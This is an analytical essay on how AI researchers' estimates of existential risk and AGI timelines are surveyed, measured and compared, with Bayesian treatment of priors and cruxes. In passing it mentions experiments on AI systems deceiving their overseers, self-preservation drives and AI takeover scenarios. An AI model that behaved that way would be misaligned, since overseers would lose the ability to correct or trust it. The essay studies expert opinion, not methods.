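# How far AI researchers disagree about AI risk, and whether to hire for disagreement

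## What a survey of AI risk beliefs measures

AI researchers disagree widely about how likely advanced AI is to wipe out humanity or permanently take control from it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, estimates a 99% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, believes the chance is effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) starts with these two estimates and examines why experts differ. Researchers also disagree about timelines, meaning the probabilities they assign to different arrival dates for a defined level of AI, often AI that matches people at most tasks. Since at least 2016, people have tried to measure these differences with mass surveys, forecasting tournaments and organised debates between sceptics and those who are worried. The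 measurements matter to anyone who bases policy on expert opinion. They may also matter to research teams whose members all think alike, since such a team might want to hire somebody who disagrees and would need a way to identify them.

Surveys of AI risk beliefs collect credences. A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim, given the evidence they have seen so far. A person's credence in an AI-caused catastrophe is informally called their P(doom), and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for estimating it. Each figure is a personal judgement about how fast AI will develop, how hard it will be to make AI systems pursue their makers' intended aims, how well governments will cope, and what else could go wrong.

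### The event and the deadline

"Doom" covers several different outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines three. Extinction means that every human has died. Irreversible collapse means that humanity has permanently lost the ability to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation, though people may still be alive. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost its influence over civilisation's direction and has no realistic way to regain it, though people may live in comfort. The outcomes overlap, but disempowerment could result from decades of delegation to AI without any disaster, while extinction would require far more to go wrong than a disaster would. Because people live across the planet in very different circumstances, an argument for extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail.

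A mass-casualty catastrophe is a different outcome, in which great numbers of people die and the survivors recover. Nobody can put a probability on it without first setting a threshold for the number of deaths. A survey designer might reasonably pick ten million deaths or a tenth of humanity, and these differ by a factor of about eighty.

Without contradicting herself, a respondent could give a 5% chance to extinction from AI, 20% to extinction or permanent disempowerment, and 35% to an AI-caused disaster that kills at least ten million people. A journalist could report any of these numbers as her P(doom).

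A person's answer to a survey question about AI risk depends on the deadline as much as on the event. The probability that something happens by 2100 can't be lower than the probability that it happens by 2050, so a person who says 10% for the next five years is far more alarmed than a person who says 10% for all of future time. The answer also depends on what the question tells respondents to assume. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by the deadline, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does, should answer 20% when told to assume it arrives and about 10% when not.

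*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) tested how much such details change answers. It gave AI researchers one of three wordings of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". When the question was about future AI advances causing this, with no deadline, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. With a deadline of 100 years, the median was also 5% and the mean was 14.4%. The third wording named human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and the median was 10% and the mean 19.4%. Both figures are higher than those for the wording with no deadline, even though an outcome with one specified cause can't be more probable than the same outcome caused by AI advances in any way. The same inversion appeared in the 2022 round of the survey. Naming a mechanism may have made the outcome easier to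 picture. Every wording also combines extinction with disempowerment, so the survey doesn't measure what respondents think about extinction alone.

Two surveys that ask similar questions may still not be comparable. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll of the audience at a Harvard event, with a question adapted from the no-deadline question put to AI researchers. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40–60% bin, about ten times the researchers' median of 5%. The paper gives several reasons: the audience chose to attend, it differed from a population of AI researchers, its members ticked bins where the researchers typed numbers, the organisers had added a parenthetical with the word "unimpeded", and more than two years of AI progress lay between the polls. Comparing the two medians doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

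Response format alone can greatly change people's risk estimates. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw example odds for rare events. AI researchers are probably less affected, given their quantitative training, but they are unlikely to be immune.

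### Credence and prior

Suppose the event, the deadline and the format are all fixed, and a respondent writes 20%. That is her credence. Her prior is the probability she gave to the claim before some stated body of evidence, and Bayes' rule connects the two. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the rule is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

The same equation holds with "not H" in place of H. Dividing one by the other removes P(E) and leaves the odds form:

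P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)].

The new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1−p), so 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose three researchers, Ana, Ben and Clara, have all read the same experiments on AI systems that deceive their overseers. Ana started with a 2.4% credence in catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 40. She thinks the results are ten times more likely in a world headed for catastrophe than in a safe one, so her odds become 10 to 40 and her credence rises to 20%. Ben started at 20% and stays there because he thinks the results were equally likely either way, which is a likelihood ratio of 1. Clara started at 50%. She had feared worse results, so her likelihood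 ratio is one quarter and her credence falls to 20%.

All three give the same number on the survey. Infinitely many pairs of prior and likelihood ratio produce that number, so nobody can infer a prior from a survey answer. The difference in their priors can show up later, for example if a reviewer finds a bug that invalidates the experiments. Ana would then drop back to 2.4%, Ben would stay where he is and Clara would return to 50%.

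A prior only has meaning relative to specified evidence, much as a probability of doom only has meaning relative to a specified event. Ana's 2.4% is her prior with respect to those experiments because it was her credence before she read them, but earlier reading had already shaped it. Economic theorists often use the word in a deeper sense. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) describes a prior as what a person would believe if stripped of all particular information, which for most people is a counterfactual that no questionnaire can collect. People who speak of a colleague with a dissenting prior usually have the more modest sense in mind, and mean a starting belief unlike the one common in the team or field.

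### What two people may disagree about

Two people may give different answers because they use words differently, and this is usually worth checking before concluding that their priors differ. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) for his respondents as AI better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists. That is a far higher standard than passing for an educated adult in conversation, and he notes that earlier surveys found answers sensitive to the definition.

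AI researchers who disagree about risk may know different facts. Of the 111 AI experts in Field's survey, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. Instrumental convergence is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would share sub-goals such as self-preservation. The least worried respondents knew the least about such ideas. Field suggests that unfamiliarity contributes to the lack of concern. That may be right, but people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it.

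People also disagree in their forecasts. In the same survey, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought that existing machine-learning methods could produce it. Someone can accept every argument that AGI would be dangerous and still give a low probability of catastrophe by 2050 because she doesn't expect AGI by then.

A survey can also measure causal models, which are beliefs about what leads to what. Field found that the experts' opinions clustered around two views. In the first, AI is a controllable tool that will have no drives of its own and that people can switch off if it misbehaves. In the second, advanced AI is an uncontrollable agent in which self-preservation drives emerge unprompted. Asked on a five-point scale whether we can always just turn off badly behaved AIs, academics averaged 2.93 and safety researchers 1.29. The safety researchers'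 average comes from ten people at most, mostly from a single fellowship programme, and about nine in ten of the people Field contacted never replied. The clusters are suggestive, but a larger sample might produce different ones.

It is easy to mistake values for beliefs in survey answers. Field also asked when humanity should build AGI, with options from "never" to "as fast as possible", and two people with identical forecasts could choose opposite ends of that scale. Values can also affect the probabilities people give. For example, whether they count a comfortable future under AI management as disempowerment depends partly on what they think humans should be in charge of.

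Priors are what remains once two people have agreed on definitions, pooled their facts and still read the same evidence from different starting points.

### Why disagreement should not last, and does

Most of these differences ought to shrink when people talk. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved a strong version of this. If two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. Common knowledge means that both know the numbers, each knows that the other knows them, and so on indefinitely. In every situation compatible with what is common knowledge between Ana and Ben, Ana's private information leads her to the same probability, *a*, so her average over all those situations is also *a*. By the same reasoning, Ben's average is *b*. But each average is the probability of the event given that set of situations,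 and with a shared prior there is only one such probability, so *a* equals *b*. Neither has to show the other any evidence, because a sincere opinion already summarises what its holder knows. Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, showed that two people with a common prior can come close to agreement in a conversation of reasonable length.

AI researchers have argued in public for years and know one another's estimates, but they have not converged. If Aumann's theorem is sound, one of its premises must fail for them, most likely the common prior. Cowen and Hanson report that theorists have relaxed most of his other assumptions without losing the result, whereas people with different priors can disagree forever. Whether reasonable people may have different priors is contested. Some hold that beliefs should differ only where information differs, while others treat a prior as something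 like a taste, beyond criticism. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists let people differ in their utilities but not in their probabilities.

A disagreement that has lasted ten years may come from different priors, but it can have other causes. Lederman (2014), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, constructed cases in which people share a prior and know each other's probabilities but still disagree, because they lack common knowledge of which prior they share or that they each follow Bayes' rule. Cowen and Hanson offer another explanation, which is that people tend to believe, without much evidence, that they reason better than others, and so give the other side's opinion too little weight.

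### How far apart two answers are

Comparing how much two groups disagree requires a measure of spread. The interquartile range is the distance from the lower quartile, the answer a quarter of the way up the ranking, to the upper quartile, the answer three quarters of the way up, so it covers the middle half of respondents and ignores the extremes. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, and a few extreme answers can inflate it. For the no-deadline wording, Grace and colleagues report an interquartile range of 19 percentage points and a standard deviation of 23. Since the median was 5%, the lower quartile must be between 0% and 5%, which puts the upper quartile between 19% and 24%. The standard deviation is larger than the mean, which is a sign of a long tail of very worried people.

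These figures measure how much people differ from one another, but they don't measure how unsure each person is. For a question about dates, that individual uncertainty can account for most of the total spread.

Both measures also weight every percentage point equally, so they barely change if the lower quartile is 0.1% instead of 1%. Those answers are far apart in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p).

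| Two answers | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of the odds | Distance in log-odds (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 1% | 0.9 | 10.1 | 2.31 |
| 25% and 50% | 25 | 3 | 1.10 |
| 0.12% and 20% | 19.9 | 208 | 5.34 |

The ratio of the odds is the likelihood ratio that evidence would need to move someone from the lower answer to the higher. Moving someone from 0.1% to 1% takes evidence about as strong as the experiments were for Ana, while moving them from 25% to 50% takes much weaker evidence. The bottom row of the table uses real figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, in which sceptical participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12% and concerned participants put it at 20%. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence 208 times more likely to appear if such a catastrophe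 is coming than if it isn't.

Log-odds suit questions about evidence and persuasion, while percentage points suit questions about what to do, because expected harm is proportional to probability. A programme that cuts the risk by a tenth lowers it by 5 percentage points if the risk is 50%, but by only 0.01 points if it is 0.1%. Log-odds are also harder to use for very low estimates. They are undefined for an answer of exactly 0%, and it's doubtful that the tenfold gap between answers of 0.01% and 0.1% reflects an equally large difference in belief.

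### Cruxes

None of these measures shows what a disagreement is about. To find out, people in AI safety look for cruxes. The term comes from double crux, a conversation method developed at the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning. Sabien (2017) described the method in *Double crux* while an instructor there. According to *Double Crux*, an entry on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this discussion happens, a factual question is a person's crux if changing their answer to it would change their view of the main issue. If this is true for both people, the question is a double crux. In the entry's example, two people disagree about whether a lake is safe to swim in because one believes there are crocodiles in it and the other doesn't. Either would switch sides if persuaded about the crocodiles, so they can go and check the lake instead of arguing about safety.

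With probabilities the idea becomes a matter of degree. Let A be the catastrophe and B some claim that bears on it, say that advanced AI systems develop self-preservation drives that their developers can't remove. Then

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B).

Suppose a worried researcher and a sceptic both put the chance of catastrophe at 40% if claim B is true and 1% if it is false. The worried researcher gives B a 50% chance and arrives at 20.5%. The sceptic gives B a 5% chance and arrives at about 3%. B is a double crux for them because learning whether it is true would move them both to the same estimate, either 40% or 1%.

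A second sceptic might agree with the worried researcher that B has a 50% chance of being true, but think catastrophe only 5% likely even if it is, because people would notice the drives and contain the systems. Her total is also 3%, so her survey answer would be identical to the first sceptic's. An experiment that settled B would end the worried researcher's argument with the first sceptic whatever it found. With the second sceptic, it would end the argument only if B turned out false, since both would then go to 1%. If B turned out true, the worried researcher would go to 40% and she would go to 5%, doubling the gap between them. By their shared estimate, the two outcomes are equally likely. Analysts can quantify an experiment's effect as the expected shift in one person's credence or the expected narrowing of the gap between two people.

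### Looking for a colleague who disagrees

Asking applicants for their P(doom) doesn't show a team leader where they disagree with the team. Suppose the team puts the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2040 at 20%, based on an 80% chance of human-level AI by then and a 25% chance of catastrophe if it comes. Two applicants both answer 3%. The first doubts the timeline, giving human-level AI a 10% chance by 2040 but catastrophe a 30% chance if it comes. The second doubts the danger, and gives human-level AI a 90% chance but catastrophe only about a 3% chance if it comes. If human-level AI arrived next year, the first applicant would become more worried than anyone on the team, while the second's estimate would barely change. A leader who wanted someone to challenge the team's assumptions about how AI systems behave would want the second applicant, but choosing by P(doom)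 alone would mean hiring the first half the time.

The same question would screen out Ana, because her estimate of 20% looks like everyone else's. But she raised it from 2.4% on the basis of one set of experiments, and she would be the first to abandon it if they failed to replicate.

So the leader would have to specify an event, a deadline and any conditions, then ask applicants how likely they think the event is and how likely each step leading to it is. She would also have to ask how much weight they give particular pieces of evidence. A record of what they thought before that evidence came in would be even better, since applicants asked afterwards can only reconstruct their earlier views. She would need to ask separately about what ought to happen and what will happen. She would also need some reason to trust the answers, because applicants who hear that the team is looking for a sceptic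 have a strong incentive to sound like one.

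## Large surveys of AI researchers

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the best-known survey of what AI researchers believe. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The medians and means discussed above come from the 2023 round, and the full account, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, appeared in a journal in October 2025. Respondents answered in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT launched, and some of their answers already look outdated. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could prove publishable theorems, but AI has progressed much faster in mathematics than they expected.

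Grace's team tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They had working email addresses for 18,459 people and offered $50 for a survey that took about 15 minutes. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". 2,778 people took part, or 15%. To keep the survey short, the team put most questions to random subsets of respondents.

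| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The long-run impact of human-level AI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

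Nearly everyone answered the question in the bottom row and one of the other three. The mean in the bottom row is oddly low, at little more than half the 16.2% in the top row. It should have been higher, because respondents had to assume that human-level AI will exist, and "extremely bad" could include outcomes milder than extinction or permanent disempowerment. The format is the most likely reason for the low mean, because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Anyone who wrote 60% for the worst had only 40% left for the rest. The median stayed at 5%, which suggests that the format mainly lowered the high answers.

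Those five-way answers also show that researchers don't divide neatly into optimists and pessimists. Most respondents (64%) gave some probability to both the best and the worst outcome. Among people who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

The team also asked about some of the beliefs behind these totals. Respondents judged how likely some leading AI systems in 2043 were to have each of eleven traits, such as behaving in surprising ways. For ten of the traits, the median answer was at least an even chance. Respondents were split on the exception, "take actions to attain power", which is the trait that matters most to arguments that AI could cause extinction.

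### One event, two dates

Respondents got one of two questions about when machines would outperform people at everything. One was about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions excluded jobs that by nature need a human, such as jury service, and were about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

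The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labor only by 2116. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The two dates should be close, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation.

The survey randomly assigned each respondent one of the two questions, so a difference between two kinds of researcher can't explain the 69-year gap. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes it, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. And the occupation question came at the end of a series, after respondents had estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job that they expected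 to be among the last to be automated. They most often named "computer and mathematical" jobs, the type most of them do. It seems plausible that people give a later date when they have just thought about the hardest job to automate.

Other influences on the date are small by comparison. The team asked half the respondents for the year in which a given probability would be reached, and the other half for the probability by a given year. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected it 11 years earlier than the others. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the forecast moved 13 years earlier. Replacing "tasks" with "occupations", along with the questions that came before, changed it about five times as much.

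So if one researcher says 2047 and another says 2116, they may not disagree. Quoting only one of the dates hides this. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, checked twenty articles that cited the survey and found seven that gave at least one of the dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both.

### What an average hides

A headline date such as 2047 also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace's team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points to estimate the probability of arrival by each year, then averaged those probabilities across respondents for each year. The average reaches 50% in 2047.

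A curve made this way looks the same for a divided field as for an unsure one. Suppose half of all researchers are certain that human-level AI will arrive in 2030 and the other half are certain that it will arrive in 2100. The average curve jumps to 50% in 2030 and stays there until 2100. It would do exactly the same if every researcher thought the two years equally likely. In the first case the researchers disagree completely and none of them has any doubt, while in the second they agree completely and all of them are unsure. The variance of the pooled forecast is the sum of the two kinds of spread:

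Var(T) = average over respondents of Var(T for that respondent) + variance across respondents of their mean dates,

where T is the arrival date. The first term is within-person uncertainty and the second is between-person disagreement. The average curve gives only the total.

The raw answers that Adamczewski published allow a rough comparison between how unsure each researcher was and how much researchers disagreed. Among people who gave years for high-level machine intelligence, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for a 50% chance and 50 years for a 90% chance, so a typical respondent's own range was about 5 to 50 years. Across respondents, answers for a 50% chance had a similar spread, from 7 years at the 15th percentile to 50 years at the 85th. For full automation of labor, the typical respondent's range was 40 to 100 years, but answers for a 50% chance ran from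 20 to 200 years, so disagreement among researchers was much larger than their individual uncertainty.

Respondents who disagreed with most of their colleagues may not have known it. Grace's team asked 671 respondents how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. Only 10% answered "a lot", while 44% answered "not much". A team that looks for dissenters by asking people whether they are one may therefore miss some.

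Adamczewski recommends plotting the middle half of respondents around the central curve. He pooled the task and occupation questions and used the median instead of the mean, which gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. For 2048, the middle half of respondents ranged from 1% to 60%. Moving someone from the bottom of that range to the top would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 150, and half of the respondents were outside the range. The charts in the original paper instead showed a 95% confidence interval for the average, which is narrow because the sample is large. A band containing 95% of the individual forecasts would cover almost the whole chart.

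Even the middle-half band mixes disagreement among researchers with differences caused by the questions, because Adamczewski pooled questions that are known to produce different answers from similar people. He concedes in a footnote that a purist might call expert opinion unstable instead of divided. No analysis of this survey can fully separate instability from disagreement, since each respondent answered only one version of the question.

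The choice between mean and median matters most where opinion is polarised. Respondents' estimates of the probability of full automation of labor by 2080 or 2100 clustered near 0% and 100%, so a mean of 50% would describe hardly any of them. The people who thought it would take many centuries or never happen also keep the mean curve from reaching 80% until 2843. The median isn't affected by how extreme their answers are, and it reaches high probabilities much sooner. Adamczewski chose the median largely for convenience and has very little confidence that it is better.

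Some forecasters would prefer to average the log-odds, which gives more influence to answers near 0% or 100%. If two people answer 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the log-odds average is 3.2%. If the first person answers 0.1% instead, the ordinary average falls only to 5.05%, while the log-odds average falls to 1.0%. Adamczewski couldn't use this method for the survey because many respondents gave 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the combined result zero. He also tried replacing the fitted curves, which often missed at least one of a respondent's three points, with curves that passed through all three. This barely changed the combined forecast.

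### Objections to the questions

Critics of the survey have focused more on the 5% than on the dates. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports complaints from several researchers who were invited to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the questions and declined. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He also objected that respondents had to assume in some questions that human-level AI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen.

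The survey's variations allow a partial check on both complaints. Only the question in the bottom row of the table included the assumption of human-level AI, and its mean was the lowest of the four. The assumption may still have raised the answers to that question, if the five-way format lowered them by more, but it can't explain the higher figures in the other rows. As for van Erven's complaint, the question that named a cause, human inability to control AI, got the highest answers. He might reply that "inability to control" is hardly a mechanism, but these results don't suggest that vagueness inflated the numbers.

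Dietterich also doubts that most respondents analyzed the risk carefully, and the survey didn't ask them to justify their figures. This objection is harder to answer, and Grace largely agrees with it in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 reply to critics. She describes the forecasts as rough estimates and notes that researchers who give such different answers must on average be fairly inaccurate. She argues that the survey is still useful because it refutes a claim people used to make, that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. She is right that it refutes this claim, and it would do so even if every figure were a guess.

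She also thinks literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability respondents gave, because some mentioned other risks in their written comments. Newspapers that reported a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity went beyond the question.

Some people are also suspicious of the survey's funding. AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace replies that she has little reason to please any particular donor because funding for this work has been easy to find. She adds that much of the money went on payments meant to attract people with no interest in the subject.

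### Who did not answer

The response rate was 15%, so the 5% median might reflect who chose to reply. Grace answers this concern in stages, and readers can check her arithmetic.

Grace first considers people who gave up partway. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. If the missing 5% were the least worried people in the sample, the true median would be at what now looks like the 47th percentile. If another 5% skipped the last extinction question, and they were the least worried of those remaining, it would be at about the 45th. Grace reports that the answer at both percentiles is still 5%. The calculation is correct, and it shows that sceptics quitting partway through would not have changed the median.

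On the question that every respondent received, 57.8% (about 1,563 of 2,704) gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. This excludes 492 people who opened the survey and answered nothing, and Dietterich may be among them. If all 492 would have answered below 5%, the share would fall to 48.9% (1,563 of 3,196) and the median to just under 5%. That assumption is extreme, though, and the median would stay at 5% if as few as 35 of them would have answered 5% or more.

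A far larger group, roughly 15,000 people, never opened the survey. In 2024 Grace added a link that let people explain why they were declining, which provides some evidence about this group. Twelve people gave reasons, and two of them cited, among other motives, opposition to the consequences they expected from such research. Grace suggests that opinion might account for about 10% of refusals and that the effect would be small. The table below tests this and some other assumptions.

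| Assumption | Share giving at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|
| Non-respondents resemble respondents | 57.8% |
| All 492 who opened the survey and left are below 5% (counting only people who opened it) | 48.9% |
| 10% of non-respondents refused because of their views and are below 5%; the rest resemble respondents | 52.9% |
| The same, with 2 in 12 refusing because of their views | 49.6% |
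| Non-respondents are half as likely as respondents to give 5% or more | 33.1% |

Grace is right that a 10% boycott would change little. But the claim that most AI researchers give such an outcome at least a 5% chance has little room for error. It would be false if 48% of non-respondents held that view, compared with 58% of respondents, and nobody can rule out a difference of that size. The claim that a large minority holds the view is much safer, because even under the harshest assumption in the table, a third of the field would hold it.

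Respondents who reported having given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5% on the extinction questions, the same as the whole sample. This is Grace's best evidence that alarmed researchers didn't produce the result by flocking to the survey, since people who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to take a survey to promote their views on it, especially when the invitation doesn't mention risk. It is weaker evidence that dismissive researchers didn't stay away.

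The team also compared the public profiles of samples of respondents and non-respondents. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, had ignored her own invitation and guessed that junior people would be more likely to reply. The comparison supported her guess, as researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average. This made little difference to the result, because 59% of the highly cited researchers who did respond gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, about the same share as among other respondents. People who had studied in Asia were also under-represented, and they tended to give higher risk estimates, so correcting for this would raise the figures. Mitchell also complained that the team left out the main conferences on AI ethics, a gap that can't be assessed by comparing respondents with other people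 who were invited.

### Does knowing more make people worry more?

A survey of this size can show how far apart researchers are, but not much about why. One clue comes from Field's much smaller survey, where the least worried experts knew the fewest AI safety concepts. In the same survey, 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so the worry extended beyond the cluster who see AI as an uncontrollable agent.

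Field hopes that explaining the concepts better would change minds. But worried people have more reason to read about them, and a third factor, such as having friends or colleagues who work on AI safety, could make people both more worried and more knowledgeable.

A table in the larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, contains an error that makes it appear to support Field's finding strongly. According to the table, 71% of respondents who had thought a lot about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. The 71% can't be right, because another table in the paper gives the first group a median of 5% for that outcome. If 71% of them had answered above 10%, the median would be above 10% too. The 71% also doesn't fit the survey's total. Together, the two percentages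 imply that about 1,000 people in these groups answered above 10%, but only about 1,030 people in the whole survey gave 10% or more. That would leave fewer than 30 among the roughly 970 respondents who had thought about the subject a moderate amount.

The most likely explanation is that somebody swapped two figures in the column for people who had thought a lot, which gives 41% as the share expecting more than a 10% chance of an extremely good outcome. Switching them back would make the comparison for bad outcomes 41% against 34%, a modest difference. That would also agree better with the extinction questions, on which people who had thought a lot gave a median of 9% and people who had thought little gave 5%.

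Researchers who have thought more about the subject are somewhat more worried, though Grace and colleagues warn that this could be because worry leads people to think about it. Researchers with more experience are slightly less worried. The share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance was 54% among people with five or more years in their field, 51% among those with ten or more and 48% among those with twenty or more. A sceptic may well know a lot about how AI systems work, which is a different kind of expertise from knowing the arguments about their dangers.

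An experiment could establish the direction of causation better than another survey. Researchers could recruit people who had never heard of instrumental convergence, for example, explain it to a random half of them, and then ask everyone for the same probabilities. If Field is right, those who heard the explanation should end up more worried. If people mostly read about AI risk because they are already concerned, the explanation should make little difference.

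### Other samples, earlier and later

Grace and colleagues compare their results with several earlier polls, and the answers vary with the sample and the question. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two of the same conferences, and the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. A 2022 survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics asked whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. In a 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors, 72% were optimistic about where AI will end up and 17% were pessimistic. The last two results are compatible, because a person can think a catastrophe plausible and still expect things to go well.

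Grace's 2024 round should show whether opinion shifted after the burst of attention in 2023. In her October 2025 reply to critics, she described its results as "coming soon".

In 2025, O'Donovan and colleagues completed a survey that was 53% larger than Grace's 2023 round. AI Impacts points out that its response rate was only 4%, and that O'Donovan and colleagues don't appear to have reported any attempt to measure the resulting bias. Grace has an obvious interest in that comparison, but a lower response rate does leave more room for the kind of error tested above. The newer survey is still useful because it covers topics that hers covered thinly, such as whether AGI is inevitable and how companies should obtain training data. According to Tech Brew (2025), respondents who believed AGI to be inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks, so expecting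 powerful AI is evidently separate from fearing it.

In a survey of 475 AAAI members, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI.

Researchers are also divided over how fast AI should develop. In Grace's 2023 survey, 35% of respondents said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. In a newer survey, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

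## Surveys inside the AI safety field

People who work on AI risk give far higher estimates than AI researchers in general. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in AI safety and related fields, surveyed its attendees. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers made public, the median probability given for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. The lowest answer, 5%, was the same as the median among AI researchers when Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 about a similar outcome within 100 years.

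Some of the spread comes from how respondents interpreted "disempowerment". One respondent put the probability of extinction alone below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility. Another would not consider humanity disempowered as long as human preferences still had a major influence on the future.

Attendees disagreed less about dates. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, whether or not anyone used it that way. The median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, with half of the answers between 2031 and 2036 and all of them between 2027 and 2045. Attendees could have given similar dates and still been unsure of them. In the discussion that followed, one commenter cited the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, whose 10% and 90% dates for superintelligence were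 168 years apart.

### Dates and priorities

Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher probability of catastrophe, but the correlation was only −0.25, so a linear fit would account for about 6% of the variance in risk estimates. With 59 respondents, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.48 to just above zero.

Timelines were more informative about what people wanted to fund. The organisers asked whether the community should put more or fewer resources into various risks, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Work against takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, averaged −0.14. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into it, while those who expected AGI later leaned substantially towards putting in fewer. Perhaps those with short timelines think nothing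 else will matter if this problem isn't solved in time, but the organisers didn't ask for reasons. A team leader could still learn something about an applicant's research priorities from her timeline, though little about her P(doom).

The funding question was ambiguous. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, suspected that some attendees imagined dividing a fixed budget while others voted for every cause to get more. This could easily have shifted the averages, but it would explain the split by timeline only if people with short timelines tended to read the question differently from people with long ones.

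### Who gets invited

Attendees agreed most about AI-enabled takeover by humans, such as a permanent authoritarian state, with 43 of the 59 wanting more resources for work on it. Kulveit attributed this agreement partly to an echo chamber. By his account, the organisers chose guests partly because they shared the outlook of effective altruism and of two of its hubs, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. The organisers then recommended memos by prominent members of the same circle, several of which argued for prioritising AI-enabled takeover more, before polling the guests and presenting the results as the views of the field's leaders. Kulveit guessed that the circle represents about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

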